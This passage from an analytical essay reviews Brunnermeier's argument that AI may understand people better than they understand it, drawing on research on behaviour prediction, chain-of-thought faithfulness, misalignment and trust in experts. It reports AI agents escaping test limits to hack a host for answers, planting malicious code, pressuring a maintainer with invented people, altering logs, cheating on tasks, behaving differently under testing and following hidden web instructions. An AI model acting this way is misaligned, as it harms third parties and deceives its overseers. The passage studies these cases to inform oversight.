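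His objection is strongest against the informal version of the concept. Rajan's slides describe one party as anticipating the other "more reliably" than the reverse, and Brunnermeier uses nearly the same words before giving his definition. An experienced car dealer anticipates a first-time buyer more reliably than the buyer anticipates him, and nobody regards that as a new kind of problem. Definition 2 excludes many such cases because it requires the dealer to predict the buyer's responses correctly under every relevant change.

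Brunnermeier can reply that people have incentives that AI systems lack. A trader who breaks a limit risks dismissal or prosecution, while an AI system responds to its objective, training, constraints and information. But the firm using the system can still lose money or its licence, and Brunnermeier accepts that organisations that build or use AI remain accountable even when it is opaque. Their managers would have good reason to restrain the AI if they could tell what it was doing.

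His better reply is that capital and margins have to be large enough to cover possible losses, so somebody has to estimate those losses, and an AI system may find positions for which the estimate is too low. Banks often use value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Suppose two portfolios each lose more than $1 million on one day in a hundred, but on that day one loses $2 million and the other $50 million. Both have the same value-at-risk, so a system told to maximise returns within a value-at-risk limit could drift towards the more dangerous portfolio without any intention to deceive.

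Human traders can exploit the same weakness, so it does not make AI a different kind of problem, but it is a reason to use larger and cruder buffers, such as lending $70 against the bond instead of $90. In this case, the tools on Rajan's list are close to the blunt rules Brunnermeier recommends.

Rajan also objected that people on both sides of the contest may have AI. The pension fund's trader could use her own AI agent and might learn from it that waiting doesn't help. A central bank could use AI in the same way. Brunnermeier writes that market participants would keep their edge even if the central bank used its own AI tools, but he does not show why. He does argue that rules generated by the authorities' AI would be too complex for the public to follow. This is a real handicap because a central bank, unlike a hedge fund, has to explain itself to the public. But it only limits the rules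 the bank can adopt, and would not stop it from using AI to study the market.

Brunnermeier also argues that using AI to check AI only moves the asymmetry. If an official's own system warns her of a trap but cannot give reasons she can follow, she still has to decide whether to trust the warning, so she has the same difficulty with her own system as with the traders on the other side.

But Brunnermeier concedes much of Rajan's point in one of his own proposals, which would require supervisors to have a more capable model than any that firms release to the public. This would help only if the supervisors' better model could offset privately held models. In that case, whoever had the better AI and could rely on its advice would have the advantage.

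## Evidence on how well people and AI systems can read each other

Brunnermeier's warning depends on three testable claims: AI systems can predict people well, people can't tell why AI systems decide as they do, and outsiders can't verify that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. He bases the first claim mainly on the models' training on human writing. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support that claim for ordinary choices, but hardly at all for the choices of an opponent who adapts.

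### Predicting people's choices

The largest test so far involved Centaur, the model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built from an open language model, Meta's Llama 3.1. They trained Llama further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, many of them between slot machines with unknown payouts. They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training and checked how much probability, p, Centaur gave to each choice those people made. The score is the average over all choices of

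−ln p

so a lower score is better, and zero would mean that the model was certain and right every time. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists use for particular experiments 0.56. In other words, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to what the person did, and the specialised models gave 57 per cent. Centaur also did better when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third slot machine.

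Some of this success may come from people's tendency to repeat themselves. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, whose odds swap halfway through. Assuming that a player will repeat her last choice predicts most of her choices but fails at the swap. When the team let Centaur play this game by itself, it shifted only weakly to the better machine after the swap, and in some runs it never shifted. In a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on, a specialised model predicted people better. In another slot-machine game, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not. The dispute matters for finance because bank depositors also repeat themselves. They leave their money where it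 is until a run begins, so a system could predict them correctly every day except the day the run starts.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an instruction to always choose the option labelled J. If Centaur had followed it, it would have predicted J every time. Instead, it still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, which suggests that it relied heavily on patterns in the sequence of choices. Its predictions were best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. By Brunnermeier's definition this is a serious failure, because new instructions are an intervention and the answer should have changed. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, complains that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, but this would worry Brunnermeier less because his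 definition tests only the answers.

### Predicting an opponent

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, studied people trying to outguess one another. They started with a game in which two players each ask for an amount of money between 11 and 20, and a player earns a bonus by asking for exactly one less than the other. As in Anna and Ben's game, the best choice depends on how many steps ahead the other player reasons. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imitate people who reason to different depths, and chose the mix of instructions that best reproduced the choices of fewer than 200 real players.

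They then drew 1,500 games at random from 883,320 new ones and had 4,500 people each play one. On average, the tuned agents gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as the Nash equilibrium did (the outcome where no player would gain by changing her choice alone) and 1.54 times as much as GPT-4o did without the instructions. The tuning seems to have been essential, because *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) reports that nearly all advanced approaches failed to reproduce how people play the original game.

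These agents predicted only first moves, but a dealer trades with the pension fund's trader every week. If the dealer predicts that she will sell near the end of the quarter and lowers its bids then, she may notice and start selling earlier, which would make the prediction wrong. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that language models playing rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma copied familiar human habits, such as changing strategy after certain results, but applied them more rigidly than people and reacted less when the game changed. Newer models may adapt better. The experiment also measured how the models played rather than how well they predicted people, and a model that plays rigidly could still predict people well.

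AI systems have also almost caught up with professional forecasters of public events. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that it trailed by only 0.26 by summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. But unlike the result of an election, which does not depend on a program's forecast on Metaculus, a trader's plans can change if she suspects that someone has guessed them.

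Brunnermeier's definition also requires answers that hold when somebody intervenes, and AI forecasters have a weaker record on such questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what, because a bad economy could both help the Democrats win and bring on the crash. The institute is measuring forecasts of causes with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what happens.

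Trading profits would be better evidence of how well a trader reads its opponents, since a trader profits when somebody else has set the wrong price. In Alexander (2026), *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of one forecasting company says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on events. Alexander believes him. But founders whose AI lost money have less reason to tell anyone, and a system can profit by forecasting events well without any information about the people on the other side of its bets.

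AI tuned on human data can predict what a typical person will do in a new situation better than the standard theories can. There is little evidence yet that it can keep predicting a particular person who is trying to outwit it. Brunnermeier's argument about central banks depends on that stronger ability, unless a committee that explains itself in public is much easier to predict than a private trader.

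### Reading a model's reasoning

Engineers can record every number a neural network computes, but they usually cannot turn those numbers into a reason for its decision. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, which a supervisor might consult for the reason. The model produces this text like any other, computing each word or part of a word from the text so far. The written steps can therefore influence the answer, but nothing in the process ensures that they include everything else that influenced it. This is why Brunnermeier calls such a rationale "another model output" and wants people to test whether it is faithful.

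An AI model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it performed. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the total while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

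Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, and they ask again with a hint that points to C. If the answer changes to C, the hint caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint often mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. This is close to what Brunnermeier means by misreading. Someone who believed reasoning that left out the hint would wrongly expect the model to answer C without it.

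However, *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It reviews tests in which researchers cut a model's chain of thought short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, and then check whether the answer changes. One of the studies it covers found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one type of hint. According to the research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, but a model can also keep producing reasoning long after its answer is fixed. A supervisor might therefore learn more from an agent that plans a trade over several pages than from one that quotes a price at once.

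People can also check a stated reason without looking inside the model. If a bank's model refuses a loan and its chain of thought lists the applicant's debts as the reason, the bank can submit the same application with lower debts. If the model still refuses, the debts did not decide the outcome. *Position* (2026) proposes using this kind of test in training, so that models learn to give reasons that match their behaviour. When the test shows that a reason is false, the bank would still have to guess the true one.

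Interpretability researchers look for the reason in the network itself. Brunnermeier cites work from 2024 by Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, who found patterns of activity inside a large model that correspond to recognisable ideas. One pattern stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge when answering unrelated questions. Lindsey's team traced how such patterns combine to produce an answer, but it got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Those prompts were short, whereas an agent that sets bond prices may work from thousands of pages of news and trading records.

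Brunnermeier is right that nobody can yet count on a complete and faithful explanation of a complex decision by a large model. His claim that people mispredict AI systems has less support, because most of this research tests explanations rather than people's predictions of what a model will do. One study that Binz and colleagues used to check Centaur comes closer to testing those predictions. Its participants predicted moves in four economic games, and they did better when the moves came from other people than when they came from an artificial agent with matching statistics. But the participants met an unfamiliar agent in a laboratory, while traders may deal with the same system every day.

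### Two kinds of misalignment

An AI system is outwardly misaligned if its developers trained it towards an objective that differs from what they want. Suppose a fund rewards a trading system only for each year's return. The system might pursue that objective by selling insurance against market crashes, which earns premiums in quiet years but ruins the fund in a crash.

Inner misalignment can arise even when the objective is sound, because the system may learn to pursue something else that coincided with it in training. Brunnermeier's example is a trading system that learned to hold long-dated bonds while interest rates fell. Suppose these bonds gain about 15 per cent whenever rates fall by one percentage point. A system that had learned to seek high returns for the risk it took would also have bought them, so the two systems' records on the training data could be identical. If rates then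 rose by two points, the system that had learned to hold long-dated bonds would lose roughly 30 per cent, before interest.

Brunnermeier writes in his introduction that misalignment becomes "undetectable" under asymmetric understanding. His example doesn't show this, because a tester could run the system on data from the 1970s, when rates rose, and see whether it sold. That would work only if she thought of the right test and the system behaved in it as it would in the market. Brunnermeier cites experiments from 2024 in which some models changed their behaviour when they had cues that someone was monitoring or testing them. He notes that these experiments used situations designed to bring out such behaviour, and he concludes only that passing a test before release may give weaker assurance about how a system behaves afterwards.

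### The incidents of summer 2026

Brunnermeier cites two incidents in which models went beyond the limits of a test. In one, OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 that models it was testing on hacking tasks, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached the open internet and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse such tasks but had meant to block their direct access to the internet. The incident looks like outer misalignment, because OpenAI wanted the score to measure hacking skill, but stolen answers would also have raised it.

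The other incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, which had switched internet access on and some safety filters off. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted without authorisation against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Brunnermeier puts the total number of such actions at 19. Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to its developer Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That was about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one of the other models' 79. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. He refused, and AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

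In October, after Brunnermeier's talk, AISI published a fuller investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded in its reasoning that its targets were part of the simulation, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A bank testing a trading agent could therefore ask whether a trade would break the rules, get the right answer, and still see the agent make the trade.

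Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the models may have been trained better or may have known they were being evaluated. This disagreement supports Brunnermeier's argument more than the incidents do. The incidents happened with safeguards off, so a bank can learn little from them about how often a commercial product would misbehave. But if the developer and a specialist government institute cannot agree on whether a model has improved or has only recognised the test, a bank buying the model is unlikely to find out.

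### Measuring differences between models

Outsiders can still learn a good deal by counting how often AI agents cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a measure of cheating on ordinary tasks. The measure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

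OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models. Google's models ranged from 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 per cent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6 per cent. A firm choosing an agent can use these figures even if nobody can explain how the models work, and the rates differ too much for it to treat all AI systems as equally untrustworthy.

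But a low rate in one setting may not carry over to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with some 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent did when that cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Vaid's agents shared a record of one another's work, which competing traders would not normally do. Even so, a bank that tested its agent alone could badly underestimate how often it would cheat in a team.

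Tests from outside can therefore show that a system is misaligned and roughly how often it misbehaves in the situations they cover. Brunnermeier is right if he means only that they cannot show a system will behave well in a situation nobody has tried.

Rajan suggested that better training and interpretability might make AI more aligned and explainable than Brunnermeier assumes. He mentioned constitutional AI, a method in which developers write down principles, have a model criticise and revise its own answers according to them, and then train it on the results. This method does not guarantee good conduct, since Anthropic, which devised it, also made Mythos 5. It could make misbehaviour rarer, but people would still need a way to check that it had worked.

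Interpretability might let researchers see that the bond-trading system was responding to a bond's maturity and ignoring its risk, so that the system's owners could correct it before interest rates rose. Neither Rajan nor Brunnermeier cites a case in which anyone has done this for a working trading system.

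## Trust in experts and what society understands as a whole

People constantly rely on experts whose reasoning they couldn't follow, so an AI system that nobody can fully explain might do little harm if somebody could vouch for it. For example, when a couple buys a house with a mortgage, a surveyor knows whether the roof will last, a solicitor knows whether the seller owns the land, and the lender knows how the payments change if interest rates rise. The couple know little about any of this, but they can still judge whether the purchase is safe, partly because they could sue a surveyor who missed a rotten roof.

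Brunnermeier calls this collective understanding, or societal understanding when the group is a whole society. Under his Definition 3, a group understands something, relative to a question, if its members' partial representations jointly meet Definition 1 when combined through institutions that each member can justifiably trust. For trust to be justified, he says, at least one member must understand each part of the combined picture, and institutions must make it possible to evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences. If no surveyor had ever seen this kind of roof, nobody would understand that part of the picture. If good surveyors existed but buyers could never find out which ones had approved roofs that later leaked, the couple would have no sound reason to rely on one.

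AI might disrupt society's reliance on experts who each understand part of a problem, but that arrangement was already unreliable. A group can fail even when somebody understands each part. Suppose an investor loses money only if two borrowers both default, and each has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of losing money is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. If both borrowers work at the same factory and would lose their jobs together, the chance is closer to 1 in 20. The loan officer may know each borrower well and the statistician may multiply correctly, yet the investor still gets the wrong answer. Rating agencies made a similar mistake before 2008, when they underestimated how many American mortgages could fail at once.

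On his slides, Brunnermeier quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari: "Within a decade, no human on the planet will understand the financial system." Under Definition 3, that would change little, because no single person understands the system now. It would be worse if nobody understood some part of it. In a 2024 Bank of England survey, about 75 per cent of financial firms used AI, but only 34 per cent reported a "complete understanding" of the technology. These figures don't establish that such a gap exists, since a firm's supplier may understand what the firm does not, and many questions don't require complete understanding.

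### Aspirin

Aspirin went on sale in 1899. Doctors learned from clinical observation and statistics that it relieved pain and lowered fever, but nobody knew how until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. The discovery did not change how doctors prescribed the drug, so Brunnermeier considers their earlier, rougher knowledge to have already met Definition 1.

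Brunnermeier gives two reasons why this worked. Aspirin's effects are stable, and it cannot adapt, strategise or fabricate evidence about itself. People also trusted the scientific institutions that tested it.

In the early 1980s, American researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox, and from 1986 US regulators required a warning on the label. Society had understood whether aspirin relieves a headache, but for some eighty years it had been wrong about whether the drug was safe for a child with flu. Vane's discovery also helped explain why small daily doses prevent blood clots, later one of the drug's main uses. Definition 3 allows for this because it applies to one question at a time. But a dangerous side effect of such a stable substance went unnoticed for decades, so a good record is weaker assurance than Brunnermeier's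 example suggests.

Brunnermeier recalls that in 1988 Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, compared monetary policy to aspirin because it "works in practice, but not in theory". The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a headache, savers and traders change their behavior in response to how they are treated, which is the basis of the Lucas critique. Central banks have therefore long had to set policy without a full explanation of how it works, even though people adapt to it.

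### How AI could weaken trust in experts

Experts often check one another by going over the same steps. An auditor can redo a calculation, and an appeal judge can follow a lower court's reasoning. Brunnermeier thinks AI may disrupt trust when nobody can independently reconstruct a decision.

But Brunnermeier's own conditions require only that somebody can evaluate performance. Suppose a bank's loan officers approve 1,000 loans and 50 borrowers default, while an AI system approves 1,000 similar loans and 30 default. The bank has good grounds to rely on the system without an explanation. The record is less help to a woman who believes the bank refused her a loan because of where she was born. An average default rate doesn't give her the reason she was refused. The bank also has no repayment record for the people it turned away, so it can't easily tell how many of them it should have accepted.

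A track record is useful only if it is accurate, so it matters that AI agents, unlike aspirin, can fabricate evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the Mythos 5 agent that tried to plant malicious code also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A lending agent with access to a bank's books could hide bad loans, as bankers have done, by extending the deadline whenever a borrower missed a payment. Auditors guard against this by getting evidence from someone other than the person they are checking. Similarly, an agent's owner can keep a log that the agent cannot alter.

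The log may still be hard to read. In an October interview reported in TicinoNews' *«L'IA potrebbe manipolare (anche) i mercati finanziari»* (2026), Brunnermeier described how about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and developed terms that people could not immediately understand. People could still tell from the log that some agents had agreed to sacrifice themselves to get information for the others.

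Cheap deception could damage trust in experts even if the experts stayed as good as before. Suppose a lender receives 100 auditors' letters a year and only one is forged, so it can accept them with little checking. If forgery becomes so cheap that 99 fakes arrive with the 99 genuine letters, an unchecked letter is as likely to be fake as genuine, even though the auditors are just as honest. The lender can call the auditor to check, but a saver reading investment advice online may have nobody to call, so she is more exposed.

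People may also trust AI too much. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list "overreliance and excessive trust" among five features of AI that could amplify risks in the financial system. This is compatible with Brunnermeier's fear, because someone could lose faith in human experts and still trust a chatbot too much. Neither attitude would help society understand anything under Definition 3, which counts only well-founded trust.

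### Evidence on trust and advice

Surveys do not show a collapse of trust in science. In January 2025 Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries, in which average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. They finished collecting answers in 2023, before AI agents were common, so the survey provides a baseline. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 76 per cent of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in October 2024, down from 87 per cent in April 2020. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI chatbots are unlikely to have caused it.

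An experiment that Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported in 2025 gives more direct evidence of what happens when people consult AI instead of a professional. The 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult a language model, and the others used whatever source they would normally use at home. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than the people without them.

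The models had the medical knowledge and the participants had the facts of the case, but they failed to combine the two. Doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient has not thought to mention. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The experiment suggests that a model's score on a medical test is weak evidence of whether a patient can justifiably rely on it at home.

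### Would society return to "mystical thinking"?

Brunnermeier makes his most far-reaching claims about a transition to AI that is too fast for society to adapt to. He thinks trust in society rests largely on trust in science. If people could no longer trace outcomes back to causes they understood, he argues, reasoning and experiment would lose their authority. In the extreme, "we might return to mystical thinking", and religion might become more important again. He offers no evidence for this beyond a reference to a talk he gave at the Vatican in 2025.

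Aspirin is a good argument against Brunnermeier, because people trusted the clinical evidence for it long before anyone could explain how it worked. He himself notes that people used electricity long before they could explain it scientifically, but he answers that agentic AI acts strategically and might deceive the people who test it. This is a reason to distrust experiments on AI agents, but it doesn't apply to most of what the agents might discover. If an AI system designed a painkiller by reasoning that no chemist could follow, the painkiller would still be a stable chemical. A hospital could give it to half of a group of patients, give the others a placebo and compare the results. Experiments would matter more in such a world, because people could no longer rely on explanations as well.

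Even if people did stop trusting scientists, they might turn to track records, to a favourite politician or to nobody at all. A milder version of Brunnermeier's claim is more plausible. People may accept a machine's answers as they once accepted an oracle's, because it is usually right and they cannot examine its reasons. Brunnermeier cites Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, who in 2021 described a growing split between prediction and understanding, with AI producing results that work for reasons people cannot state. An investor who buys a bond on her AI system's advice need not believe anything supernatural, but she may not notice when that advice stops being good.

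Brunnermeier has since stated the wider warning with varying strength. In the October interview he said, according to TicinoNews, that people can no longer understand the intentions of AI agents, while the agents understand exactly what people do. That claim is stronger than the paper's and goes well beyond the experiments on predicting people. The summary of his December essay, *When machines understand more*, which interest.co.nz reprinted, is more cautious and uses "could", as the paper does.

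### How AI could add to what society understands

Brunnermeier accepts that AI could also strengthen trust. It could improve the checking of information, solve old puzzles, teach people and help them discover new institutions, although he doesn't describe what such institutions would look like.

Brunnermeier's evidence on teaching comes from Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program stronger than any person to judge each move. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than earlier novelties. This is good evidence that people can learn from a system whose reasoning they initially misread. But Go's rules never change, and players can study the program's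 recommended moves for as long as they like, whereas a hedge fund would have every reason to keep its trading agent's best strategies secret.

AI might also narrow existing gaps in understanding between firms and their customers. Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, describes a writer who subscribed to the New York Times online and found that he could cancel only by telephone. He never cancelled, and the payments stopped only after a thief stole his credit card. Page expects AI to help consumers search for products, understand what they are buying and defend themselves when something goes wrong. With such help, a saver might understand the fees on her pension without a human adviser explaining them.

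Brunnermeier nevertheless concludes that the harmful forces would outweigh the beneficial ones at first and that society's understanding would initially decline. He measures neither set of forces, and in Go, the one case for which he has data, human players improved. His conclusion may be right for finance, where people gain more from deception than they do in Go, but it is a judgement for which he gives little support.

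### Mathematics and proofs that nobody has absorbed

Mathematics is a hard case for Definition 3 because a proof can now be shown to be correct beyond reasonable doubt without anyone understanding it. A proof assistant is a program that checks that every line of a proof written in a formal language follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier lines. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they do not have to follow the argument.

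In a public lecture in July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said AI was increasingly strong at producing and formally verifying proofs but weak at explaining them and working them into textbooks and mature theories. Brunnermeier reports that Tao calls this mismatch "proof indigestion". According to Plus Magazine, Tao thinks a result's entry into the canon, the theory that mathematicians teach to the next generation, is the most valuable part of the process and the part AI can least optimise. AI systems also benefit from that work. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao credits their success to "very mature theories and textbooks".

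On 11 September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems a week earlier. The medallists accepted that language models can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding. They reasoned, according to 第一财经's Chinese report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), that a solution to a famous problem has usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians then discuss and simplify, sometimes over decades, until students can learn them. The medallists complained that some AI solutions had appeared too hastily for anyone to extract the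 new ideas or credit earlier work.

They also worried about how mathematicians learn. Teachers set problems so that students develop the abilities they need for research, and an instant answer defeats that purpose. In South Korea, *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) quotes the mathematician Eom Sang-il, who says that more and more papers come from non-mathematicians who used a language model to find a counterexample and do not understand the contents. If that became normal, society would have more theorems but fewer people able to explain them.

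The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The proof is thousands of pages long, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret AI's proofs as well.

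His example fits Definition 3 well, since different specialists understood different parts of the classification. It also shows how such an arrangement can fail. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004, with more than a thousand pages. A proof assistant would not have accepted a proof with that gap, but it would not have helped students learn the subject either.

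Brunnermeier says that a verified proof which no mathematician can absorb is correct but stays outside collective understanding. By his own definitions, whether it stays outside depends on the question being asked. If the question is whether the theorem is true, the proof counts as collectively understood, much as aspirin did. Some people understand how the proof assistant works, others can check the proof with a different one, and no further correct detail would change the answer. The proof also cannot adapt to the people checking it. But nobody can say why the theorem is true, or whether it would still hold under weaker assumptions, so the medallists are right that something is missing. William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, had that kind of question in mind in 1994 when he wrote that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026).

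The same distinction would apply to a proof in finance. Suppose an AI system proved that the software of a clearing house, a firm that guarantees trades between buyers and sellers, could never pay out more than it held. A supervisor could rely on the result without following the proof, provided she had checked that the formal statement described the real software. But if the clearing house changed its rules, she would not know whether the result still held, and she would have to ask the AI system for a new proof after every change.

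## Checking what AI produces

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but no such test exists for most of what finance produces, such as investment advice, fund documents and new kinds of securities. In an annex to his paper, Brunnermeier argues that AI will make these things so cheap to produce that checking them becomes the bottleneck.

Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 89 and 97 do takes only seconds. Financial regulators depend on this difference. Suppose a firm needs 100 hours to write a prospectus, the document that describes an investment to buyers, and an official needs 10 hours to review it. Ten officials working 40 hours a week can review 40 prospectuses a week, which is enough if firms file 30. If AI lets firms file 3,000 a week, the office needs 750 officials,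 even though each review still takes 10 hours.

Brunnermeier writes that checking any single item would remain cheaper than producing it. This can't be true of human checkers if producing the item is nearly free, because ten hours of an official's time cost far more than a prospectus that AI wrote for a dollar. It could be true if machines also did the checking.

Brunnermeier attributes the shortage to the fact that checking a document requires at least some understanding, while producing one, genuine or fake, requires none. Some mistakes also take effect before anyone can check them. If an AI agent with access to a saver's account reads a web page with hidden instructions to transfer her money, it may follow them. A reviewer could correct bad written advice the next day, but by then the transfer would have gone through.

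Easier checking would not necessarily help people keep up with AI either. When a computer can test answers, an AI system can try ideas and learn from the results thousands of times. Brunnermeier therefore expects AI to pull ahead fastest in mathematics, programming and the parts of finance that rely on mathematics.

### Signatures and watermarks

One remedy is to attach proof of origin to a document. A bank can sign a letter digitally by using a secret key to compute a code from the text. Anyone can then use the bank's public key to confirm that the code matches the text, and changing a single digit of the letter breaks the match. A developer can also watermark its model's output by building in a pattern that software can later detect, such as using certain words slightly more often.

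Signatures would greatly help a lender who receives 99 forged auditors' letters along with 99 genuine ones, because software could discard the forgeries in seconds. But they would not show whether an auditor had counted correctly, and a bank can validly sign terrible advice. Brunnermeier compares such marks of origin to credit ratings before 2008, when investors relied on certifiers with poor incentives. He concludes that these marks shift the problem of trust without removing it.

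Brunnermeier also warns that people can strip or forge watermarks and signatures, which is a more serious problem for watermarks. A fraudster can have another model reword a text, or use a model that never adds a watermark, so text without one may still come from AI. Forging a good signature generally requires stealing the key, so a lender can screen letters by refusing any that are unsigned.

### Panels of AI checkers

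Another remedy is what Brunnermeier calls "swarm validation". A bank might have a hundred AI systems assess a new security, and buy it if most of them rate it sound. The bank's managers would not have to follow the reasoning. But he objects that if the systems are near-copies, they will miss the same problems, so their agreement will be weak evidence that the security is sound.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much the agreement is worth. Score each checker 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If *n* checkers are equally reliable, the variance of each score is *v* and the correlation between any two checkers' errors is ρ, then the variance of their average score is *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. With *m* independent checkers it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checkers that the panel is worth:

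effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred checkers are equivalent to 100 independent checkers if ρ is 0 and to one if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 100/50.5, or about two. Adding another 900 makes almost no difference, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Lowering ρ to 0.1 would raise the effective number for the original hundred to about nine.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*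 (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Three studies applied the formula to panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had models judge how pairs of sentences relate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product data for online shops.

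| Source | Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
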